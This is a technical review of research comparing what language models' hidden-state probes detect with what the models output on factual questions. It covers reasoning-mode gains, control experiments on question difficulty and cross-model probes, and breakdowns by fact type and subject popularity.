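Researchers can suppress a reasoning model's chain of thought to see what it recalls directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) does this by forcing an empty reasoning block, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues) does it by switching off reasoning in Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Model | Questions | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain |
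|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | +14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | +6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | +13.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% | +4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% | +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% | +0.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% | +11.2 |
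| Gemini-2.5-Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% | +7.3 |

Except for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these gains are larger than the gains from probes on similar questions. Using a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy on EntityQuestions by an average of 2.5 points over greedy decoding, though the models were smaller and older.

The questions rarely need several steps of inference. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact, and those labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning didn't benefit more from reasoning than the rest. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions and from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, roughly four fifths of the improvement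 from real reasoning.

Part of this gain may come simply from having reasoning switched on. But the long filler consistently did better than a single "Let me think.", so the extra computation helped as well. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

If a model can recover facts when meaningless text comes before its answer, a direct answer is a poor measure of what it can output, because the model has to start writing right after the question, without further computation. A probe that beats the direct answer may be benefiting from the extra text it reads, as P(True) does.

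Reasoning can also mislead a model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of Gemini's answers were correct when every fact in the chain of thought was right, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Most of this difference seems to come from hard questions, which produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the fitted slope was 0.86, so a question answered correctly 50% of the time after correct reasoning would be answered correctly roughly 43% of the time after flawed reasoning. Keeping only the chains of thought with correct facts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%, but checking the facts required a web search.

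For a broader set of models, Calderon and colleagues report that reasoning recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encodes but doesn't know directly. They count a fact as known only if more than half of the gradable responses, out of eight, are correct on each of four questions. A model that answers one question correctly half the time and the others every time would fail this test 64% of the time, and 36% of those failures would become passes on a second attempt without any reasoning. Borderline cases like this may account for some of the recovery, but 40 to 65% is too high for them to explain all of it.

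*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often write out some reasoning before the answer even in their no-thinking mode. In six models, this was least common on yes-no questions and most common on open-ended ones, which are the kind used to measure recall. Comparisons of thinking and no-thinking modes may therefore underestimate the effect of reasoning unless researchers check that the no-thinking answers contain no reasoning.

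Better prompts add little accuracy once a model reasons. In Ma and Hewitt's experiments, telling models to "think step-by-step" raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four models. One of them, GPT-5.2, went from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA.

Training helped more. Rewarding GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA training questions raised its exact-match accuracy on other TriviaQA questions by 27.1 points, but most of that gain came from putting answers in the expected form. When another model extracted the answer before grading, accuracy rose by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the more obscure SimpleQA, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The trained model often gave the right answer sooner, without visibly better reasoning.

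None of these studies measured a probe's lead with reasoning on and off. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) has a suitable design because it changes only the reasoning setting, but its probe detects an error inserted into a multi-step problem. The closest evidence on factual recall comes from Xi and colleagues, who found that their probe and majority vote nearly tied for reasoning models. That suggests a small remaining gap, though their probe wasn't well suited to comparing answers.

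### Where the probe keeps its lead

P(True) doesn't close the gap for every model, since the probe stayed far ahead of it for Mistral and Gemma. On TruthfulQA, *Representation Engineering* found that a score based on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B's hidden states beat the model's own ratings by 27 points. The hidden-state score needed only a few examples, so this is the strongest evidence of a gap that doesn't depend on a large training set, unless the small model handled the rating scale badly.

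Probes have their largest lead over prompted verdicts on a different task, recognising responses that contain claims unsupported by a supplied text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested this with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which read each text with a response that another model had written. Probes on their hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, while asking the same models directly gave 0.418 to 0.728. The probe's lead was at least 0.166 for every model.

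The probes learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompt included no examples. The worst prompted result, from Llama-3.1-8B, was below chance. Reversing its verdicts would have raised its AUROC to 0.582, which suggests that the prompt suited the model poorly. The same study includes LettuceDetect, a text classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset's annotations. Its AUROC was 0.864, only 0.015 to 0.030 below the probes', and at the default cut-off it had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Most of the probes' lead over the prompt therefore disappears when the competitor also learns from labelled data. However, LettuceDetect is a separate model, and it is unknown what the four models would output after similar training.

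### Gaps before and after

A negative gap means the output did better than the probe. The table leaves out reasoning and the removal of "unsure" because those experiments didn't include a probe.

| Stronger baseline | Test | Gap before | Gap after | Same unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B, written answers | 51.7 points | 33.8 points | No: the probe labels answers and the output writes them |
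| Few-shot prompt | TruthfulQA MC1, LLaMA-7B | About 50 points | About 42 points | Yes, but the probe's accuracy is an estimate |
| Rating each answer | TruthfulQA MC1, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 28 points | 27 points | Yes |
| Rating each answer | TruthfulQA MC1, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 18 points | 4 points | Yes |
| Rating each answer | TruthfulQA MC1, LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 40 points | 11 points | Yes |
| P(True) instead of P(a\|q) | Volvo B58 question, Gemma-2-9B | 0.625 in K | 0.375 in K | Yes, but for a single question |
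| Adjusted cut-off | Ten yes-no datasets, five models, CCS | 8.4 points | 4.0 points | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | Yes, but the output comes from a changed model |
| Fine-tuning | SciQ, GPT2-XL | 2.7 points | −6.9 points | Yes, with the same caveat |
| Fine-tuning | CREAK, GPT2-XL | 12.4 points | −4.0 points | Yes, with the same caveat |
| Highest P(a\|q) instead of greedy decoding | EntityQuestions, 1,000 samples | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | Yes |
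| Trained text classifier instead of a prompt | Unsupported claims, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.166 in AUROC | 0.030 in AUROC | Yes, but the classifier is a separate model |

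## Control experiments on what a probe's score reflects

Stronger prompts and fine-tuning can raise generated-answer accuracy. Probe accuracy can also be too high, because a probe learns to use anything in the hidden states that helps predict the labels, whether or not it relates to the fact in question. The wording of TruthfulQA's answers is one example, and the database form of inserted answers may be another. Control experiments have found several more.

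### Probes on the question alone

To measure how much of a probe's score comes from recognising easy questions, researchers can fit a probe before the model has written anything. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did so for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the last token of each trivia question and averaged it separately over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly and those it answered wrongly. The line between the two averages gives a direction *w*, and a new question's score is its position along that line:

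$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the averages. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same labels using only a separate OpenAI model's embedding of the question's text. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models. All training was on TriviaQA.

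| Test questions | Hidden state | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the hidden states for five of the six models, even though it had no access to the model whose answers it was predicting. On the other factual questions, the hidden states did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's abilities that the question's text doesn't provide. Part of this information may be recognition of famous names. Among the birth-year questions that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered correctly,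 those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The question about A. A. Milne also scored highly, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, showed that a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters can predict fairly well whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The highest value was on ParaRel, where Llama is right on nearly all questions in some domains and wrong on nearly all in others, so recognising the domain is almost enough to predict the result. A classifier can also exploit questions with two options, which are easy to guess, and incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a classifier can learn which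 kinds of question have this problem.

Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the training and test questions came from different domains. The encoder's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and the AUROC of a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The hidden states' lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, but on a dataset of long-form questions the same change reduced it from 0.15 to 0.07. Seo and colleagues treat the lead as a measure of self-awareness. This seems to overstate what it shows, because AUROCs aren't additive and a tiny encoder may miss properties of a question that any large model would represent, such as how well known a person is.

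Their results on output probabilities matter more for the gap. They asked Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its first answer token as a confidence score. On the original datasets, the hidden states predicted correctness better than this score did. After the controls for question type or domain, the order reversed on three of the four datasets:

| Dataset | Hidden states, original | Output, original | Hidden states, controlled | Output, controlled |
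|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.732 | 0.738 |
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.731 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same order after the controls. The probe's lead over the output in this experiment therefore seems to have come mostly from features of the questions. A linear probe might have lost less than the neural network did, because it has less capacity to learn quirks of its training data.

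### Why difficulty cancels out within a question

Suppose that a probe's score is the sum of a part *g* that depends only on the question and a part *f* that also depends on the answer. For a correct answer *a* to question *q* and a wrong answer *w* to a different question *q′*, the difference in scores is

$$s(q,a) - s(q',w) = \left[g(q) - g(q')\right] + \left[f(q,a) - f(q',w)\right]$$

Difficulty raises a pooled AUROC because, when *q* is easy and *q′* is hard, the first bracket can order the pair correctly even if *f* is useless. When both answers belong to the same question, as in K, the first bracket is zero and only *f* affects the order.

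The problem is worst when each question has a single greedy answer. The question then fully determines the answer, so a probe on the question alone could in principle reach an AUROC of 1. Orgad and colleagues used greedy answers, and their results at different tokens show how much of a probe's score might come from the question:

| Questions | Model | End of question | End of answer | Share of above-chance score available before the answer |
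|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 74% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.92 | 76% |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.93 | 70% |
| Math | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.92 | 52% |
| Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.95 | 49% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the probes at the end of the question and the end of the answer may use different information. But it fits the selection results. Answers to trivia questions add the least to what the probe can already predict, and choosing among samples with a probe also had the smallest advantage over majority vote on trivia.

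### Another model's hidden states

If a probe's score reflects something specific to one model, that model's own hidden states should predict its correctness better than another model's do. *Masked by Consensus* tests this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answers the questions by greedy decoding, and its labels record whether each answer is correct. To predict whether Llama will be right, for example, the paper fits separate logistic regressions to the hidden states of Llama, Gemma and Qwen at the end of the question, all with Llama's labels. It fits a fourth to representations from an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.

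On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's hidden states were slightly better than the others at predicting Gemma's correctness, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of Llama's and Qwen's. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states are more informative in general, rather than that they contain special information about Gemma's own abilities.

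Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, and this could hide a real difference. A probe on Gemma's hidden states that predicted Gemma's correctness perfectly would also be right about Llama on 80% of questions, without any information from Llama. The experiment therefore keeps the probes trained on all questions but tests them only on those where exactly one of the two models is right. (Training on these questions alone would let a probe predict Llama's success by reversing its prediction for Gemma.)

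On this subset, the models' own hidden states did better than other models' hidden states in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They had no such lead in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the other models' hidden states tended to do better, though only 142 to 216 questions were left for each pair of models.

The paper puts the factual lead at about 5%, which is probably the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

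$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

When the experiment was run with Qwen3-32B as an additional source, this share averaged 4.5% for the three smaller models, and the lead in AUROC averaged 0.022. Both values are averages over layers; at the best layer, the lead in AUROC was about 0.046. Seven of the nine leads remained statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's own hidden states led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but had no lead on Mintaka.

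Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so the best outside source had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own hidden states about 0.53. By the same calculation, the models' own hidden states reached only 0.50 to 0.57 across the nine combinations, compared with about 0.75 for Gemma on all the TriviaQA questions. Most of what makes correctness predictable from the question is therefore not specific to the model.

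The selection of questions can also push the outside AUROC below what it would be if Gemma's hidden states contained only general information about the question. On every question where only one of Gemma and Llama is right, signs of Gemma's success in its hidden states are signs of Llama's failure, and vice versa. The lead is still evidence of model-specific information, because this effect depends on such information, but its size may exaggerate how much a model's own hidden states add.

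This information could come from the model retrieving facts, which would explain why the factual lead is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliable from about layer 10 to 15 and grows with depth. Another test replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. Probes on the hidden states for these sentences kept 54% of their above-chance score on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, so much of the signal depends on which people and things a question mentions.

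All of these probes take only the question as input and predict whether a model will answer it correctly, whereas the task in the ranking experiments is to identify the correct answer among candidates. The same control would be harder to interpret for ranking, because whether an author wrote a book doesn't depend on the model. Llama's hidden states could rank Gemma's candidates well just because Llama encodes the same facts. A source with very little factual knowledge, such as the small encoder that Seo and colleagues used, would make a better control there.

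### Moving a probe to another dataset

A probe that has learned to recognise correct answers in general should still work on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat their best output-based method, which used the lowest token score within the answer.

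Their measure also inflates the probes' scores. If a transferred probe had an AUROC below 0.5, they scored it as if its predictions were reversed, so 0.4 became 0.6. Every result is therefore at least 0.5, and even a useless probe would usually score slightly above 0.5.

The exceptions were mostly datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all test recall, and between several tasks that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truthfulness. This is a reasonable reading, but some probes had only a small lead over the output-based score to begin with. On TriviaQA itself, the lead was 0.10 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and only 0.04 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a modest loss in transfer would erase Llama's lead.

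A probe trained on TruthfulQA can lose much of its accuracy on other datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA using LLaMA-2-7B-chat. It labelled 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, almost the same accuracy as the best probe of Li and colleagues, but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.0% on TruthfulQA, 19 points below the probe, and 63.3% on the other datasets, 9 points above it.

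Liu, Chen and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on kinds of task not in the training data. Average accuracy rose to about 70% for LLaMA-2-7B-chat and to 77.1% for Mistral-7B. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. They interpret these results as support for a single direction that separates true from false across tasks.

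The evidence is weaker for factual recall than for the full set of tasks. The next table shows the mean-difference probe's lead, in percentage points, over the model's own verdict or the probability of the answer, whichever did better.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SciQ | Average of all eight test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | −2.2 | +2.3 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
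| Mistral-7B | +2.8 | +3.2 | +8.0 | +12.8 |

The average lead is about 2 points on the three question-answering datasets. The larger averages in the last column depend on summaries and sentence completions. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned on the same training data to judge answers, averaged 77.7% accuracy across the eight datasets, 7 points higher than the probe.

A probe trained on many datasets can still learn shortcuts. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for TriviaQA and several other datasets, while the correct answers came from the datasets themselves. If GPT-4-turbo's answers have a recognisable style, a probe could learn to detect it in some datasets and use it to classify answers in others. Testing the probe on false answers from a different source would show whether this happened.

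The results in *No Answer Needed* are also encouraging, since a probe trained on trivia also worked for birth years and cities. Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with the models' stated confidence, which was close to chance for several models, but not with token probabilities, the comparison that mattered for Orgad and colleagues. Directions learned on the narrower datasets were mostly orthogonal, apart from a few pairs such as cities and notable people. The probe transferred most consistently in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but that is only one model.

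Cencerrado and colleagues also suggest that models encode factual and arithmetic correctness separately, because the trivia probe failed on GSM8K. But the same probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 on simple sums, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A sum such as 5 plus 2 may be closer to recall than a multi-step word problem is. Hidden states can predict success on mathematics when the probe is trained on it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that probes trained on maths and coding problems predict success clearly better than question length and word frequencies do.

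In practice, developers still collect labels for each new task. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a small Qwen 3.5 model decides when to reason for longer and when to pass a question to a person. They fine-tune the model on labelled examples of each task so that its hidden states both before and after the answer predict whether the answer is correct. In five of six comparisons, the score from the hidden states after the answer let fewer wrong answers through than standard confidence scores did at the same rate of deferral. This shows that hidden states are useful when labels for the task are available, but it reveals little about what the original model encoded, because fine-tuning changes the hidden states.

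### Random labels and untrained models

Researchers who probe language models for grammar have long worried that a probe might learn the task instead of revealing what the model represents. Belinkov's review of probing covers two standard controls for this problem.

In the first control, the experimenter replaces the real labels with random ones and retrains the probe. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, and Gekhman and colleagues trained on 4,000 answers, so a linear probe without other constraints could normally fit any labels for those answers perfectly. Training accuracy is therefore uninformative, and the probe has to be judged on held-out data. If every answer gets its own random label, nothing the probe learns in training helps it predict the held-out labels, so held-out accuracy should be 50%.

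The control is more informative when related items share a random label. On TruthfulQA, an experimenter could give all paraphrases of one answer the same random label and then split the data as Li and colleagues did. If the probe matched the random labels on 65% of held-out answers, it could only have done so by memorising paraphrases. The real accuracy minus this control accuracy, often called selectivity, would then be a fairer measure than the 83.3% alone.

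A control experiment on EntityQuestions could give each answer name a fixed random label. Gekhman and colleagues kept names from appearing in both the training and test questions about spouses, but a large record company is the answer to many questions. A probe might learn that such a name is usually right and rank it highly without using the song or album in the question. The control would measure how well a probe can memorise names in this way, but not whether it did so when trained on the real labels.

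The second control keeps the real labels but replaces the model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture and random weights. The copy has learned no facts, but its hidden states still depend on the tokens in the text, so a probe can use them to detect negations, answer length and recurring names. The probe's accuracy must therefore come from such features and its own training. If a probe on an untrained LLaMA-7B labelled 70% of TruthfulQA answers correctly, only about 13 points of the 83.3% reached by the probe on the trained model could reflect what the model had learned.

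None of the main gap studies seems to have run either control. Roger ran the closest test, which gave CCS probes random weights but left the language model unchanged. The six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues used on TruthfulQA partly substitute for an untrained model, as do the text encoders used to predict success from the question. The random-label control, at least, would take little compute, because the hidden states already exist. Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probes in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

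### Which gaps the controls threaten

Question difficulty is the biggest threat to results that pool greedy answers from many questions, such as Orgad and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA. It hardly affects Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe, since each TruthfulQA question has both true and false answers. It can't create the gaps on two-option questions or the gap in K, because both are measured by comparing answers to the same question.

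The comparison between models limits what a question-only probe can show about self-knowledge. It isn't direct evidence about any of the gaps between probes and written answers, because nobody has applied it to candidate answers.

Transfer to other datasets is the most damaging test for the TruthfulQA gap. A probe with nearly the same accuracy lost its whole lead on other datasets, so the 83.3% score can't be evidence of a general ability to detect truth. The hidden states could still contain information about truth, since probes trained on many datasets did somewhat better than the output. Gekhman and colleagues did not run a transfer test for the gap in K. They trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, while P(True) had no training on any of them. Testing the probe on a fifth relation would show how much of its lead depends on having trained on the relations it is tested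 on.

Controls with random labels and untrained models could lower both the TruthfulQA gap and the gap in K. The TruthfulQA gap is more likely to shrink because shared paraphrases and wording are known problems in that dataset. For K, an untrained model would have to rank a correct name above the trained model's own wrong guesses, which are mostly names of the same kind. Recurring answers might help it with record labels and manufacturers but should help much less with spouses, so these two controls are least likely to remove the gap for spouses.

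## Which facts show the largest gaps

Most published gaps are averages over a whole dataset, but a probe helps more on some questions than others. Researchers have broken down their results by how consistently the model answers, what kind of fact is involved and how well known the subject is. The consistency breakdown groups questions partly by whether the model gets them right, so some large gains follow almost automatically from the grouping.

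### Error types from repeated answers

Orgad and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, their types cover 96% of the errors:

- Mostly correct: at least half of the answers are right, with occasional errors.
- Consistently wrong: one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once.
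- Two competing answers: a correct and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by five or less. Asked which letter appears in no US state's name, the model answered Q (correct) 15 times and X 15 times.
- Many answers: the samples contain more than ten different answers. Asked who wrote *The Kill List*, the model gave 22 names, including the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, once.
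- Refusals: the model declines to answer at least half of the time.

A question can belong to two types, for example if one wrong answer appears 15 times and the other 15 samples are nearly all different. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding, then accuracy when the probe chose among the 30 samples.

| Type of question | Mistral, base | Llama, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
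| Mostly correct | 98% → 91% | 98% → 95% | 88% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Consistently wrong, correct at least once | 3% → 27% | 6% → 35% | 11% → 53% | 12% → 43% |
| Two competing answers | 48% → 54% | 44% → 66% | 32% → 78% | 43% → 60% |
| Many answers, correct at least once | 38% → 38% | 46% → 54% | 23% → 56% | 28% → 52% |
| Refusals | 8% → 13% | 8% → 16% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 27% |

Using the probe raises instruction-tuned Mistral's accuracy by 33 to 46 points on the three question types where the model has no clear preference for the correct answer. The base models gain much less, and base Mistral gains nothing on questions with many answers. Where a model is mostly correct, the probe changes little, except that it makes the base models' answers worse.

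The paper's main text also reports a substantial gain on questions with many sampled answers, none of them correct. This is impossible, because a probe can only choose among the samples. The appendix reports 0% probe accuracy on these questions and shows the 33-point gain on questions with many sampled answers, at least one of them correct, so the main text almost certainly names the wrong subtype.

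### What the types select for

The question types are defined by the same samples that the probe chooses from, which affects the gains. By definition, majority vote is right on practically all the mostly correct questions and on none of the consistently wrong ones. Any method that sometimes departs from the majority will therefore lose accuracy on the first type and can only gain on the second. For the Welsh town, choosing at random between the two different answers would be right half the time without any knowledge of Wales.

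The probe does better than a coin toss. Compared with majority vote, a coin toss should lose about as much on the mostly correct questions as it gains on the consistently wrong ones, if both types have similar numbers of different answers. For instruction-tuned Mistral, the probe loses 10 points on the mostly correct questions and gains 53 on the consistently wrong ones. For base Mistral, it loses 9 points and gains 27, but it still does worse than majority vote over all questions (62% compared with 65%), presumably because the mostly correct questions are much more common.

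Questions with two competing answers give the clearest evidence. The model generates the two answers about equally often, so majority vote is right about half the time (46 to 53%). The probe is right on 54 to 78% of these questions, with an average of 64.5% over the four models. Greedy decoding is right less than half the time, so the probe's gain for instruction-tuned Mistral is 46 points over greedy decoding but only 28 over majority vote.

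On questions that instruction-tuned Mistral often refuses to answer, much of the probe's gain could come from avoiding refusals instead of recognising correct answers. A random sample from the model is right on 6% of these questions, but at least half of the samples are refusals. If three quarters were refusals, choosing at random among the remaining answers would give a correct one about 24% of the time, close to the probe's 28%.

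Large gains on a few types also produce only a small overall gain if those types are rare. Instruction-tuned Llama gains 17 to 31 points on the types in the four lower rows of the table but only 4 points over all questions. Those four types probably make up less than a third of the dataset.

It would also be hard to use the probe only where it helps. Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to predict a question's type from the hidden states of the greedy answer. These reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions the model consistently got wrong and 0.61 to 0.68 for those with two competing answers. Sampling can reveal a split between two answers, but when 29 of 30 samples agree, it can't distinguish questions the model mostly gets right, where the system should use the majority answer, from those it consistently gets wrong,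 where the system should use the probe's choice.

### Spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors

A breakdown by relation avoids this problem because the relation is fixed before the model answers. In the ranking experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe beat every external score on all four relations in all three models. They discuss how much the probe's relative lead varies between models, but not between relations.

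Small differences between relations are hard to interpret because each model answered only 400 to 448 test questions per relation. If the probe's lead in K has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions and the external K is 0.6, the relative gap for one relation has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so two relations could differ by up to 9 points by chance. Grading adds to the uncertainty, because the judge was less precise on manufacturers than on record labels. In early experiments, using a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions, so the four kinds of fact don't seem to need different probes.

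The result covers only relations whose answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Of the 24 relations they considered, Gekhman and colleagues judged seven too easy to guess, including professions, capitals and the language of a book. Another 12 have no single clear answer, including places of birth and death, headquarters, owners and founders. None of the 24 has a date as its answer.

The gap could differ by type of fact. For professions, a probe trained on labelled answers could learn that "actor" is often right and rank it highly without any information about the person. P(True) has no such training, so the gap might be large for a reason unrelated to hidden facts. For places, the gap would depend on whether the judge accepts "France" when the gold answer is "Paris".

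Dates are an interesting omission. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), whose "probes" are questions put to a model and not classifiers, reports that models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% for capitals. It attributes this to the fact that any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess. This would help an experiment on hidden knowledge, because the candidate years all have the same form and an inserted gold answer would look no more like a database entry than the model's own guesses do.

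### Datasets and topics

In Liu and colleagues' tests on two-option questions, the probe beat the model's output by 12 to 21 points on CREAK, 3 to 5 on SciQ and about 1 on BoolQ. The output's accuracy on CREAK was at chance, so this ranking is weak evidence of which facts a model encodes but doesn't output. Topic made little difference in two other studies. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, they found no clear pattern in which categories improved most. Park and colleagues' probes gained about 3 points on MMLU's humanities questions and almost nothing on its social science and STEM questions.

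Orgad and colleagues tested the same four models on three datasets that require recall: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, asked here without the supporting documents), and questions about who played a given role in a film. The table shows how far the probe's AUROC at the answer's last token exceeds that of the best output-based score in each case.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Film roles |
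|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.08 |

Film roles show the largest lead in three of the four models, but the differences between datasets are small. They also come from AUROCs pooled over questions, so a probe that detects famous films would have an advantage.

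Instruction tuning seems to affect the gap at least as much as the dataset does. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC is almost the same before and after tuning (0.84 and 0.85 for Mistral, 0.82 and 0.83 for Llama), while the best output-based score falls from 0.85 to 0.75 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.79 for Llama. This fits an explanation of hidden knowledge that Calderon and colleagues mention, in which post-training may introduce new knowledge that interferes with the use of what the model learned before. The comparison is imperfect because the base and tuned models write different answers, so each probe judges a different set.

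### Popular and obscure subjects

Facts about obscure subjects could show large gaps, since a model may have seen them often enough to recognise them but not to write them. None of the main probe studies seems to break down its gap by the subject's popularity. The best available evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth.

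Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21.3 points. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern in all the strongest models and concluded that these models store rare facts but have difficulty accessing them.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, which shrinks the gap between popular and rare facts. It counts as recalled only if the model passes all four questions, which widens the gap. If the tests were independent, Gemini's results would imply a pass rate of about 93% on each encoding test for popular facts and 77% for rare ones. On each recall question, the rates would be 96% and 89%. The gap would then be larger for encoding (16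 points) than for recall (7 points), the reverse of the published result. Tests of the same fact are certainly not independent, so the true gaps lie somewhere between these figures and the published ones. Still, the published gaps of 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall are weaker evidence than they look that rarity affects recall more than encoding.

Small models also fail to encode many rare facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and the difference in encoding between popular and rare facts is much larger for the 4-billion-parameter model than for the strongest models. Since a probe can't find a fact that the model doesn't encode, the largest gaps in models of the size that most probe studies use might be for moderately well-known subjects, because these models already give the most popular facts in their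 answers and never learned the rarest. Gekhman and colleagues could test this with their existing scores, since their questions come from Wikidata entries that link to Wikipedia pages.

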